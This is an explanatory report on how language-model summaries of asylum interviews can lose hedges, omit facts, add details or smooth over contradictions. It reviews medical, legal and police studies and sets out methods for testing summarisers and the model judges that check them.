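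Where the applicant's statements differ, the summary needs both versions and any explanation. The Home Office warns that a refusal may be flawed if it rests on a significant contradiction that the interviewer never raised. In the excerpt, the interviewer did ask about the screening interview and the applicant gave a reason. The decision-maker has to know that reason, even if they don't believe it. The summary should also keep self-corrections. If another document says the detention lasted three days, a reader who knows that the applicant first said "three" before correcting himself can see that he was unsure.

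A summary must keep the interviewer's questions, because answers can mislead without them. The applicant thought "Was it reported?" meant in the newspapers, so he answered "No". A summary stating that he did not report the attack would be wrong, since a lawyer had written a complaint for him. The questions also show what the interviewer failed to ask. Nobody asked him what the men did to him in the cellar, so a decision-maker should not hold his silence about it against him.

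The summary should also keep the interviewer's notes about distress. Interviewers must record the length of each break, the reason for it and any break the applicant declined. They should also note if they suspect that the applicant is reluctant to reveal something. These notes can explain a gap in an account, but they cannot show that the account is true, because officials must not use demeanour to judge credibility. In the excerpt, the applicant began to cry after describing the beating. Under the Home Office guidance, the interviewer should have asked him after the break whether he wanted to add to that answer or move on. Instead, the next question was about the cellar.

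### A fluent summary and its score

A language model might produce a summary like this:

> The applicant's brother was a member of the party, and the applicant put up posters for him. Around January, five police officers came to the applicant's shop and asked where his brother was. They hit the applicant with a stick and took him away in a van. They held him in a cellar for two days and then released him. A lawyer wrote a complaint for him.

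The summary is easy to read and has the events in the right order. The table compares it with the excerpt, using semicolons to separate facts.

| Answer | Facts the summary keeps | Facts it leaves out or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | His brother was a member; he put up posters for his brother | He was not a member himself |
| 2 | Men came to his shop; it was about January | None |
| 3 | None | There were maybe four or five men |
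| 4 | None | The men wore ordinary clothes; a neighbour told him last month that they were police |
| 5 | The men asked where his brother was; they hit him with a stick; they took him away in a van | He cried and had a break |
| 6 | They held him in a cellar | It was perhaps under a garage; it smelled of diesel; he could hear a school bell |
| 7 | They held him for two days; they let him go | He first said three days |
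| 8 | None | He thought the question was about newspapers |
| 9 | A lawyer wrote a complaint for him | None |
| 10 | None | At screening he said that the police had never detained him; he says he did not know then that the men were police |

The excerpt contains 23 material facts, and the summary keeps 11 of them. The summary makes 13 statements in all. The transcript supports the 11 that give those facts, but not the other two, that there were five men and that they were police. Both are hardenings, because the applicant was unsure of the number and had only heard from a neighbour who the men were.

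Four measures show how well the summary does:

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of summary statements supported | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Share of material facts kept | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Share of hedges kept | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Share of inconsistencies kept | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The four hedges are "I think", "maybe", "my neighbour told me" and "perhaps". The summary keeps only the first, as "about January". One inconsistency is between three days and two. The other is that the applicant denied in the screening interview that the police had ever detained him, but said in the substantive interview that they had. An inconsistency counts as kept only if the summary gives both versions and any explanation the applicant offered.

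A developer who published only the first figure could call this summary 85 per cent accurate. A lenient checker might give it 100 per cent, reasoning that five is within "four or five" and that the applicant did mention police. Leaving things out does not lower this score. A summary consisting only of "A lawyer wrote a complaint for him" would score 100 per cent for supported statements, even though it keeps only one of the 23 material facts.

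Researchers call the first two measures precision and recall. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes methods that break the source and the output into simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and then compare the two lists. These methods commonly combine precision and recall into an F1 score. For this summary it would be (2 × 11)/(13 + 23), or 61 per cent, which does not reveal that both inconsistencies have disappeared. The format also has no obvious way to record doubt. "Police, detained, applicant" is the same fact whether he recognised the men himself or heard about them from a neighbour. Malin and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can miss complex or nuanced information.

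The counts involve some judgement. Someone else might treat the stick and the van as one fact, or leave out the school bell. Losing the bell also matters much less than losing the applicant's explanation of what he said at screening. Whoever scores a summary should therefore list the material facts before reading it, because otherwise they may be tempted to treat whatever it contains as what mattered.

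### Errors that help and errors that harm

Suppose the file also contains the lawyer's complaint, written before the screening interview, which refers to "four police officers". A caseworker who compares it with the summary will find four men in one document and five in the other, and may count this against the applicant. But the applicant said "maybe four or five", which is compatible with the complaint. The summary created a false contradiction by turning his estimate into a definite five.

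The same caseworker will see no problem with the word "police", which appears in both documents. In the transcript, however, the lawyer apparently knew before the screening interview that the men were police, while the applicant says he learned this only last month. Perhaps the lawyer guessed, or found out and never told him, or perhaps the applicant's explanation is untrue. The Home Office allows decision-makers to seek an explanation in writing after the interview, but a caseworker who relies on the summary will not know there is anything to ask. Replacing the men with "five police officers" has therefore hidden this inconsistency as well as introducing another.

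Omissions can also work against the applicant. A caseworker who reads only that the men held him in a cellar may find the account vague, even though he described the smell and a sound from outside. If the caseworker then finds in the screening record that the applicant denied ever being detained by the police, the summary will not show that he has already addressed this apparent inconsistency.

A summary that introduces a false contradiction may lead the Home Office to refuse a refugee's claim, and one that hides a real contradiction may lead it to accept an untrue claim. These errors affect different people, so they do not cancel each other out. Applicants and the department both have reason to want the details kept.

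### Deciding what the summary is for

How much of the specification a summary has to meet depends on its use. A manager who allocates cases, or a caseworker who is about to read the transcript, may need only a short overview:

> The applicant says he was beaten and held in a cellar by men looking for his brother, a party member. Question 4 covers who the men were, question 7 covers how long they held him, and question 10 covers a difference from his screening interview.

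This summary states only four of the 23 material facts: the brother's membership, the men's interest in him, the beating and the cellar. It would be useless as the basis for a credibility finding, but it is a better overview than the longer summary because it states nothing more definitely than the applicant did and directs the reader to the answers that need care.

A decision-maker who makes findings from the summary needs all 23 facts in the specification, but a summary containing them would be nearly as long as the excerpt and so have little point. Real transcripts contain more routine and repeated material, which a model can safely cut, but the passages that matter most for credibility are likely to be the hardest to shorten.

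The Home Office therefore has to decide what ACS is for before anyone can set a pass mark. Its rule that decision-makers must read all the evidence implies that ACS is for orientation. A test designed for that purpose might reasonably ignore the omission of most hedges, but passing it would not show that the summary was safe to base findings on.

### CASPER, a scheme for crime witnesses

*Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026) describes CASPER, a method for summarising interviews with crime witnesses for police investigators. It produces three separate summaries of each testimony. One covers event details (what happened, where, when and in what order), one covers factual details (the witness's objective claims), and one describes the people involved.

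A small language model, Llama 3.1, first answers five set questions about what happened, who was involved, when, where and how. For each of the three summaries, it then writes five further questions, answers them and condenses the answers into at most 150 words. Another model, GPT-4o mini, reviews the draft three times, as a police officer, an inspector and a senior inspector, and its comments guide the revision.

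This process can correct mistakes about who did what. For example, a maid had found her employers apparently dead, but CASPER's first draft said that the mistress of the house entered the apartment and found herself unconscious. The revised version had the maid enter. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined 120 samples and found at least one of five types of error in 18 per cent of CASPER's summaries, compared with 34 per cent of those GPT-4o wrote alone. Thirty volunteers also rated CASPER's summaries as more complete, at 4.7 out of 5 against 4.1. However, the volunteers were graduate students in computing and linguistics, not investigators, and all the testimony was in English. The models are now old, and current ones may make fewer errors.

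The larger difficulty for asylum work is that none of the three summaries has a place for how sure the witness was, how they knew something or what they had said in an earlier interview. The invented applicant's explanation about his screening interview would not fit into any of them. The reviewing model's instructions mention contradictions and lies, but they do not require the summary to give both versions of a statement with the witness's explanation. The model must also check whether the summary avoids ambiguity. If the witness was unsure, this criterion could reward a summary that makes the testimony sound more certain than it was.

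Bhardwaj and colleagues tested CASPER on 376 testimonies in which annotators had labelled every question and answer. Besides the three kinds of detail, the annotators had a label for "filler", meaning irrelevant or redundant exchanges. In one testimony, a witness described a delivery boy who received a plea for help "as feedback" after dropping off an order. Asked again what the feedback was, the witness repeated the plea and added that it came as a text message on his phone. The annotators labelled this second exchange as filler. The researchers later marked CASPER's summary as slightly wrong for calling the message a text, although the witness had called it one.

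The difference matters little in that case. In an asylum interview, however, the account may change, or a misunderstanding may become clear, when the interviewer repeats a question. The invented applicant mentioned his lawyer's complaint only when the interviewer asked a second time.

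## How language models change what a witness said

No published study appears to have measured whether language-model summaries of real asylum interviews preserve hedges, inconsistencies and the other details that officials use to judge credibility. Two recent papers come close. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of anti-Muslim bias in language models, describes a test in which a model condenses a refugee's case file to 100 words for the officer deciding the claim, but the numbers in its results table are illustrative placeholders. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compares how people and models label themes in 150 interview transcripts that a language model wrote, but it does not test summaries.

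The available measurements come from other kinds of record, mostly medical. A medical consultation resembles an asylum interview in that one person asks questions, the other answers from memory, and someone else may later act on the written version. But it usually needs no interpreter, and the doctor is not looking for signs that the patient is lying. These studies are therefore a better guide to the kinds of error to expect from ACS than to how often it makes them. ACS reportedly uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so results for older models still matter even where newer models do better.

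### Hardening

Doctors write "possible pneumonia" when the evidence is incomplete, and that word can determine whether the patient has another scan or starts treatment at once. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether language models keep such words. It used 1,200 clinical documents, including sections of hospital discharge summaries, radiology findings and pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 expressions showing how certain the writer was about a medical statement and sorted them into five levels: definitely absent ("no evidence of"), probable, possible, undetermined, and something to check for.

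Three models from 2025 then summarised the documents for a clinician taking over the patient's care. Each model did this under two instructions. The basic one only described the task. The guarded one also required the model to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged.

| Model | Instruction | Statements that appear in the summary | Of these, same level of certainty | Of these, made definite |
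|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Basic | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Guarded | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Basic | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guarded | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Basic | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Guarded | 59% | 56% | 29% |

With the basic instruction, all three models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five statements into definite ones. The guarded instruction, which is only a few lines longer, reduced that share to about one in four.

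Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives the share of original statements that reached the summary with their certainty intact. This was 23 or 24 per cent with the basic instruction and between 33 and 42 per cent with the guarded one. The other statements were left out or changed in certainty, which was not always an error.

The models made a statement less certain than the original only about 2 per cent of the time, whereas random errors would have gone in both directions. In an asylum summary, the same bias towards certainty would make applicants sound surer than they were, as when "maybe four or five" men became five in the summary of the invented interview.

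The models did worse when they rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. With the basic instruction, they preserved the level of certainty in only 34 to 39 per cent of the statements they included. If a developer asks for a simple summary of an asylum interview, it may therefore lose more hedges than a professional handover would.

Failure to recognise hedges explains only part of the problem. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the certainty of 500 expressions, it chose the right level 78 per cent of the time. They suggest that models may have learned to drop hedges by training on texts whose writers had removed them for simplicity, but they did not test this.

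About a third of the 9,184 expressions behind these percentages are plain negations, such as "no" or "denies", rather than hedges. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the program's extractions and judged 82 per cent of them correct. The five levels record how certain a writer was but not how the writer knew, so the benchmark cannot show how often a model would drop "my neighbour told me", which may matter more in an asylum claim than "maybe".

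Applicants also hedge conversationally, while these documents contain the written hedges of doctors. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) transcribed 74 long Japanese videos on medical subjects and had a small model, Qwen2, summarise the transcripts. Relative to the length of the text, conversational hedges such as "maybe", "I feel that" and "I wonder" fell by about four-fifths. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" became more common, but not by enough to make up the difference. The summaries read more like written explanations than speech, and they were not simply more assertive, since words expressing certainty also became rarer.

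Wake and colleagues then asked another model to decide whether each video was medically sound or misleading. Using the summaries instead of the full transcripts made the model more likely to pass both kinds of video as sound. It passed 32 of the 64 misleading videos from the summaries, but only one from the transcripts. It also passed eight of the ten sound videos from the summaries, compared with four from the transcripts.

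If the same happened with asylum testimony, a summary could make a false account more believable by removing the hesitation and confusion in the original. The evidence for this is weak because the videos were not interviews, the summariser was small and old, and one researcher decided which videos were misleading. A model also made the judgements, and a caseworker might react differently. But the experiment did test how reading a summary affects judgements of whether an account is true, which most studies of summarisation do not.

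### Omission

Most of the errors that people find in AI-drafted medical notes are omissions. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reviews several audits of such notes. In one, trainee doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial products, and omissions made up 54 per cent of one product's errors and 83 per cent of the other's. In another, which used 14 simulated consultations and five products, the share was 76 per cent. In a third, published in 2024, researchers gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4, and 86 per cent of the errors were omissions. These are shares of errors, so they do not show how often a note leaves something out. In a further study, doctors who reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18 per cent of them.

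For their own census, Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations through three commercial products that draft notes for doctors. Most of the consultations were British or American recordings, many with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The products produced 565 notes. A language model searched every note for errors 12 times and flagged 13,678 possible errors, 5,898 of which it rated important enough to pursue. The researchers then had two models from different companies try to refute each of these, and a third settle disagreements. The 618 errors that survived were in 177 of the notes, or 31.3 per cent. A doctor who checked 21 of the 618 agreed with 20, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample.

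Omissions made up only 23 per cent of the errors that the judges upheld, a much smaller share than in the earlier audits. This is probably mainly because Fox and colleagues had told the judges to reject any proposed error that they could defensibly refute. It is easier to argue that a missing fact was unimportant than that a wrong dose was right. The judges upheld 32 per cent of the proposed errors in doses and measurements but only 6 per cent of the proposed omissions.

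To see how much the standard mattered, the researchers had one of the judges reassess 1,295 of the proposed errors under a more lenient instruction, which was to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note went on file. The share it upheld rose from 9 to 79 per cent. The share of notes in this sample with at least one error rose from 28 per cent under the strict process to 96.5 per cent under the lenient one, so a supplier could truthfully quote either figure for the same notes.

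For asylum work, the strict figure is probably too low. The judges upheld only 4.5 per cent of the alleged cases of a note presenting a plan or possibility as done or definite, the lowest rate for any type of error. Such changes may often be harmless in a medical note, but in asylum testimony the difference between what someone planned and what they did can decide whether a decision-maker believes them. The judges also rejected some alleged omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That would not be a good enough reason if an asylum summary kept a fact but dropped the applicant's explanation of it.

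Some of the errors in the census have close parallels in testimony. The asylum examples in the table are invented.

| In the consultation | In the note | A similar error in an asylum summary |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's pain "started yesterday" | It began on a specific date in August 2026 | "Last winter" becomes "January 2025" |
| The doctor says the patient still has to arrange a heart test | The patient had the test that day | "I was going to complain" becomes "He complained" |
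| The patient's grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had it | The brother's party membership becomes the applicant's |
| The doctor asks whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin | The doctor explained the risks in this consultation | "Did they threaten you?" becomes "They threatened him" |
| The patient reports inflamed knees | The patient denies swelling and redness | "They did arrest me" becomes "He denies having been arrested" |

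How much an error matters depends on the setting, and dates are an example. The census has 44 findings in which a note replaced a relative time, such as "yesterday", with a calendar date, and the judges rated only two of them highly important. A product that has the date of the consultation can often convert "yesterday" correctly. But in an asylum claim, a date that the applicant never gave can create a false contradiction.

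These findings about dates came from the two products that worked from audio. The third product worked from written transcripts, as ACS does, so its results may be the most relevant to ACS. It had the fewest errors, and 21 per cent of its notes contained at least one. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, however, because they cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of its input.

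In 22 of the consultations, the transcript-based product left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. A note might, for example, contain advice on treating gastroenteritis without mentioning that the doctor suspected it. An asylum summary could similarly list an arrest, a beating and an escape but leave out why the police wanted the applicant. Without that reason, the decision-maker cannot tell whether the claim comes under the Refugee Convention.

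*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on Korean court rulings. In the part on summaries, the models judged whether a ready-made summary of a ruling was accurate, but did not write summaries themselves. On average, they were right 86 per cent of the time when the possible fault was invented content and 60 per cent of the time when it was an omission. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58 per cent on omissions.

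In one example, the Supreme Court held that a mortgage was void because the signer lacked the capacity to understand it. The summary correctly stated this result but left out why the Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning, and the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary as accurate. An asylum summary that got the outline right but left out an explanation would look just as complete.

Across the benchmark's four tasks (summarising, finding precedents, identifying legal issues and analysing evidence), GPT-4o scored 0.84 out of 1 at recognising invented content but only 0.49 at recognising omissions. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, scored 0.93 and 0.53, so it was only slightly better on omissions. These results do not show how often GPT-4o leaves out material facts when it summarises, because the benchmark tested whether it could recognise omissions in summaries it had not written, and that part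 used just 11 source items.

### Additions

British police found that a language model had added details to a witness statement it drafted. Hertfordshire Constabulary was trying out ADA, a tool that turns an interview into a draft statement. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) reports that one draft described a woman as "of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview.

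The detail is plausible and adds little to the story, so a reader has no reason to question it. But if the witness later tells the court that the woman was tall, a defence lawyer can point to the statement and suggest that the witness has changed her account. Even if the police correct the draft before the witness signs it, they should disclose the earlier version, which the defence may use instead. An asylum applicant could face the same difficulty if an official treated a model's invention as something the applicant had said. Such additions could also help a false claim, because they make an account look more detailed and officials take detail as a sign of truth.

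Calder and colleagues identify 15 police tasks that language models could perform in England and Wales and 17 risks of using them. They also give 42 examples of how a case might be affected. They do not measure error rates, so the invented description shows that such additions occur but not how often.

Additions made up 29 per cent of the verified errors in the medical census. Many filled a gap in the recording. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. When another patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Two products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

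A medical note normally has a place for the patient's name, allergies and examination results, which may encourage a model to fill in each one. Fixed headings in an asylum summary, such as "date of arrest" or "identity of persecutors", could have the same effect. Fox and colleagues did not test this explanation. They recalculated the share of notes with an error after excluding invented identities and dates, because a product connected to the patient's records might have avoided those, and it fell from 31 to 25 per cent.

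### The middle of a long transcript

In 2024, the leading models often summarised the middle of a long text less accurately than its beginning and end. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, on collections of news stories and scientific articles, and also examined existing summaries of much longer material. They matched each summary sentence to the best-fitting part of the source and used a small model to check whether that part supported it. In four of the six collections, sentences about the middle were generally less well supported than those about the beginning or end. However, on the longest texts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the middle.

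The position itself may not have been the cause, because the middle of a scientific article also contains different material from the introduction and conclusion. Wan and colleagues therefore rearranged the sources so that the most important part came first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarise each version. Putting it in the middle produced the worst summaries in two of the five collections tested. It produced the best in two others, by less than a percentage point, and fell between the other versions in the fifth. The two collections in which the middle position gave the best summaries consisted of single articles divided into sections, which resemble an interview transcript more than a bundle of separate news stories does.

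GPT-4o therefore does not reliably neglect the middle, but it can be sensitive to where information appears. This could matter in an asylum interview if the applicant describes the persecution between a long series of background questions and the closing ones. The test measured only whether the source supported what the summaries said, so it would not have detected a summary that left out the whole middle of an interview.

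Some obvious remedies did not work well. Telling GPT-4o to concentrate on the middle of the text helped with some collections but not others. Summarising each part separately and then merging the results produced less faithful summaries than summarising the whole text at once, so splitting a long transcript into pieces does not necessarily protect its details. These results predate the best current models, which may do better, but they remain relevant to ACS if it still uses GPT-4o.

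### Contradictions and exceptions

A summary that must be short and coherent has little room for an account that changes. Models from 2026 still tend to turn mixed evidence into a firm conclusion. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They had seven AI systems write research reports based on many documents, and picked out the main conclusions. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence.

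Every system overstated at least 22 per cent of its conclusions enough to mislead a reader. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 overstated about a quarter on each of the four sets of questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 overstated between 45 and 54 per cent, and Google's Gemini Deep Research at least 85 per cent. The problem therefore persists in newer models, and its frequency depends heavily on which model is used.

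ACS's rate could well be lower, because it summarises a single transcript, while the systems in this study had to find and combine many documents. But a transcript can also contain conflicting evidence, such as the invented applicant's "Three days. No, two." *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research in which models summarising conflicting studies tended towards a false consensus.

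A model can also record a statement that the speaker went on to correct. In one consultation in the medical census, a doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately corrected this to a wrist brace. Two of the three products recorded the thumb splint as the treatment given. All the findings of this kind come from that one consultation, so they don't show how often the error happens. A summary that made the same mistake with the asylum applicant's answer would record "three days", and he would seem to change his story if he later said two.

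Exceptions and limits can disappear in a similar way. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, with the original scientific texts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

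A scientific summary overgeneralises when, for example, it presents a result from one group of patients as true of everybody. Testimony is usually about particular events, so a summary of it would overgeneralise by turning one event into a habit or one person into a group. "A policeman hit me once" might become "The police beat him". This makes the persecution sound worse, but it also replaces a specific memory with a general statement, which officials may consider vague. The researchers studied summaries of scientific findings, so their results do not establish how often this would happen with testimony.

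### Tone and the speaker's background

Summaries can change how a person comes across even when the facts are right. In the summaries of the Japanese videos, words expressing emotion became about a fifth less common, and words about time and social relationships also declined. Calder and colleagues warn that a model may remove the emotional tone from a victim's statement. British asylum officials must disregard demeanour, so losing that tone should matter less to them than losing an expression of uncertainty, but it could hide the shame that explains a gap in an account.

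The safeguards that prevent models from producing offensive language may also cause changes. Calder and colleagues point out that a model may drop or soften swearing, although the exact words can be part of the evidence for an offence. In an asylum case, an attacker's insult may be the best evidence of his motive. If a summary replaces a slur about the applicant's religion or sexuality with "they insulted him", it removes the link between the attack and one of the Convention's five reasons.

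They also suggest that a model could make several people's accounts too similar. Police officers' statements about the same incident are often alike already, and rewriting could make them almost identical, so a defence lawyer might accuse the officers of collusion. A husband and wife who claim asylum separately could have the same problem if their summaries described different memories in the same phrases.

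There is less evidence on whether models treat some speakers differently. Calder and colleagues cite a study of care records in which the emphasis of the summaries differed with the patient's gender. *TriBench-Ko* tests this less directly. It changed a person's gender, nationality or social position in a ruling where this made no legal difference, and checked whether the models still judged statements about the ruling correctly. The four best models were right in only 65 to 70 per cent of cases after changes of gender, and in 80 to 100 per cent after changes of nationality. These figures cover only a few rulings and four kinds of legal task, and they measure correct answers, so they do not show that the models favoured men or women.

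How a person speaks may also affect how a model rates what they say. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models evaluated job interviews in which candidates gave either hedged or confident answers. The models described 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones as lacking detail. The difference is small. Because the models were rating candidates, not summarising their answers, the result would be more relevant to a tool that commented on the quality of an applicant's evidence than to one that only condensed it.

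Calder and colleagues list dialect, learning difficulties and speaking English as a second language as possible causes of error, but give no error rates for summaries. The applicant's own dialect is less likely to appear directly in an asylum transcript, which normally contains the interpreter's English. The model may instead misread an idiom that the interpreter translated literally, or an unusual English phrase that the interpreter chose. If interpreters for some languages tend to use less standard English, applicants who speak those languages could receive worse summaries, but no one has yet measured this.

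### Comparison with human summaries

People also make these mistakes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the medical census, Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' notes against transcripts of the same consultations. All 53 notes in a British collection had at least one important discrepancy, and the average was about 11. The 45 notes in an American collection averaged about seven. In the British notes, 56 per cent of all discrepancies, large and small, were missing facts. Some discrepancies turned a tentative statement into a definite one. One doctor said "I think you've got a little contusion", meaning a bruise, and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

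These counts show that a summary written by a person can also be unfaithful. They do not show that the clinicians were worse than the products in the census, because the researchers used a different standard of review and a doctor's note is not meant to reproduce everything in a consultation.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and model summaries more directly, in several subject areas and with both human and model judges. When the judges assessed informativeness and faithfulness separately from fluency, they rated the human summaries higher on both. If this also holds for asylum interviews, a careful caseworker's summary would be better than a model's. A caseworker's hurried notes might not be, and like a model's summary, they could leave things out and state things more firmly than the witness did.

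## Testing a summariser before and during use

To find out how often a summariser loses a fact that matters, someone has to compare its summaries with the transcripts. A supplier's accuracy figure or a few well-written examples will not show this. Before the tool goes into use, testers can run it on a fixed set of transcripts and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. Once caseworkers are using it, testers need to check a random sample of the summaries it produces.

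### Checking one summary

The tester first reads the transcript, without looking at the summary, and lists the material facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues give rules for making such lists from medical consultations. Each entry contains a single fact and a short quotation that supports it. If the speaker was unsure or the wording is unclear, the entry must preserve the doubt. The researchers added the last rule after a model turned garbled speech into confident facts. They had to discard a third of its lists for one set of recordings, and several corrections reduced the share to 7 per cent.

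The tester then grades each fact by how much its loss would matter. In an asylum case, a fact could count as critical if losing it alone might change the decision or the credibility finding, and as supporting if its loss would matter only together with others. The table applies these grades to five facts from the invented interview and its fluent summary.

| Fact | Words in the transcript | Grade | In the summary? |
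|---|---|---|---|
| He was not a party member | "No, my brother was" | Critical | No |
| A neighbour told him that the men were police | "my neighbour told me on the phone" | Critical | No; it calls them police officers |
| He explained why he had denied being detained by police | "I did not know then that they were police" | Critical | No |
| They took him away in a van | "took me away in a van" | Supporting | Yes |
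| The cellar smelled of diesel | "It smelled of diesel" | Supporting | No |

After checking whether the summary contains every listed fact, the tester checks whether the transcript supports each statement in the summary. The second check is needed because a summary can contain all the listed facts and also an invented one.

Hedges and inconsistencies need a separate check, because someone ticking off facts may accept "five police officers" as correct. For each hedge, the tester records whether the summary kept it, left out the whole statement or made the statement definite. For each inconsistency, the tester checks whether the summary includes both versions and any explanation. These results give the four measures described earlier.

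Making the list takes time. The lists that Fox and colleagues made averaged between 25 and 33 essential facts per medical consultation, and a fifty-page asylum interview would probably contain many more. But testers can reuse the list for every new version of the summariser.

### Who should grade

The graders need to know how asylum decisions go wrong. An experienced decision-maker and a lawyer who represents applicants would make a good pair, since they may notice different losses. They should grade independently, and neither should work for the supplier.

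The percentage of facts on which two graders agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If each grader independently labels a random 90 per cent of facts critical, they will agree on about 82 per cent of all facts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

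Fox and colleagues measured a kappa of only 0.18 for agreement between two models that graded medical details without written definitions. With definitions, examples and a fixed order of questions to ask about each detail, kappa was 0.66. The second test used a different pair of models and more details, so the written rules may not explain the whole improvement. An independent clinician who applied the same rules to 12 errors chose the same grade for nine of them and was one grade away on the other three.

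Fox and colleagues used the lower grade when their graders disagreed. Doing the same in an asylum test could conceal serious failures, so reporting the result under both grades would be better.

Experts also disagree about what is missing. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had two clinicians mark omissions in the same documents. On a scale where 1 means they marked exactly the same omissions, their agreement was 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for consultations.

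The rules for counting errors should be written down before anyone sees the results. The census of medical notes showed how much the reviewers' instructions can change an error rate, and the choice of reviewer mattered too. Fox and colleagues found that, under the same strict instructions, one model flagged 28 per cent of a sample of notes and another flagged 55 per cent.

### Why a model judge overlooks omissions

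Because checking by hand is slow, developers often give the source and the summary to a second model and ask it to find errors. Malin and colleagues reviewed automatic checks and found that models used this way commonly agreed with people more closely than other methods did. Older methods that count shared words, for example, would give similar scores to "five" and "four or five". But a model that generally agrees with people may still miss omissions.

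*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of medical notes, each made up of a good note and a copy with one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202. Fox and colleagues used 495 of the pairs to compare eight designs of model judge. The designs covered every combination of three choices: whether to ask only about unsupported statements or also about missing information, whether to request a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or eight times.

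The researchers measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the good note, counting a tie as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

In real use, the judge has no good copy for comparison. The two designs that did best at finding notes with omissions flagged 40 and 42 per cent of them, but also flagged 32 per cent of the good notes.

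A model checking a summary can look up an added statement in the transcript, but it has no words to search for when something has been left out. To find an omission, it has to work out everything the summary should contain and then notice which part is absent. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggests why this is hard. In every test, models were better at deciding whether a given item belonged in a set than at listing the whole set. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models were much worse at finding deletions than insertions, even with the original and edited documents side by side.

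Fox and colleagues tried several remedies. Instructing the judge to report important omissions helped one judge a little, raising detection from 13 to 26 per cent, but it still flagged 12 per cent of good notes. Using software to rewrite the instructions produced no gain that carried over to new notes. Allowing the judge to reason at length raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A model from another company, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on additions and alterations, so the weakness on omissions was not limited to one supplier.

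People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and found omissions about as often as wrong statements.

### Checking fact by fact

Model judges do better if they first list the facts and then look for each one. A question such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" gives the model something definite to find. Fox and colleagues based two checks on this principle.

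In the fact-by-fact check, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes unsupported entries and grades the rest, and a model then decides whether each fact is in the note. The check flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the good ones.

The decision rule matters because an average score would barely distinguish good notes from notes with an omission. Good notes contained 95.3 per cent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 per cent, because one missing fact among about 38 changes the score only slightly.

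The single-prompt check has one model make the list, check it and give a score, with plenty of room to reason. It flags any note that scores below ten. It caught 36.9 per cent of omissions, wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of good notes, and cost about 5 cents a note instead of 45. However, it produces only a score, while the fact-by-fact check names the missing fact so that a person can look it up.

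Both checks therefore miss most omissions, especially when the note drops a fact from its main place but mentions it elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, the fact-by-fact check caught none and the single-prompt check caught four. The fact-by-fact check is also weak at finding additions, so it needs to be used alongside an ordinary model judge.

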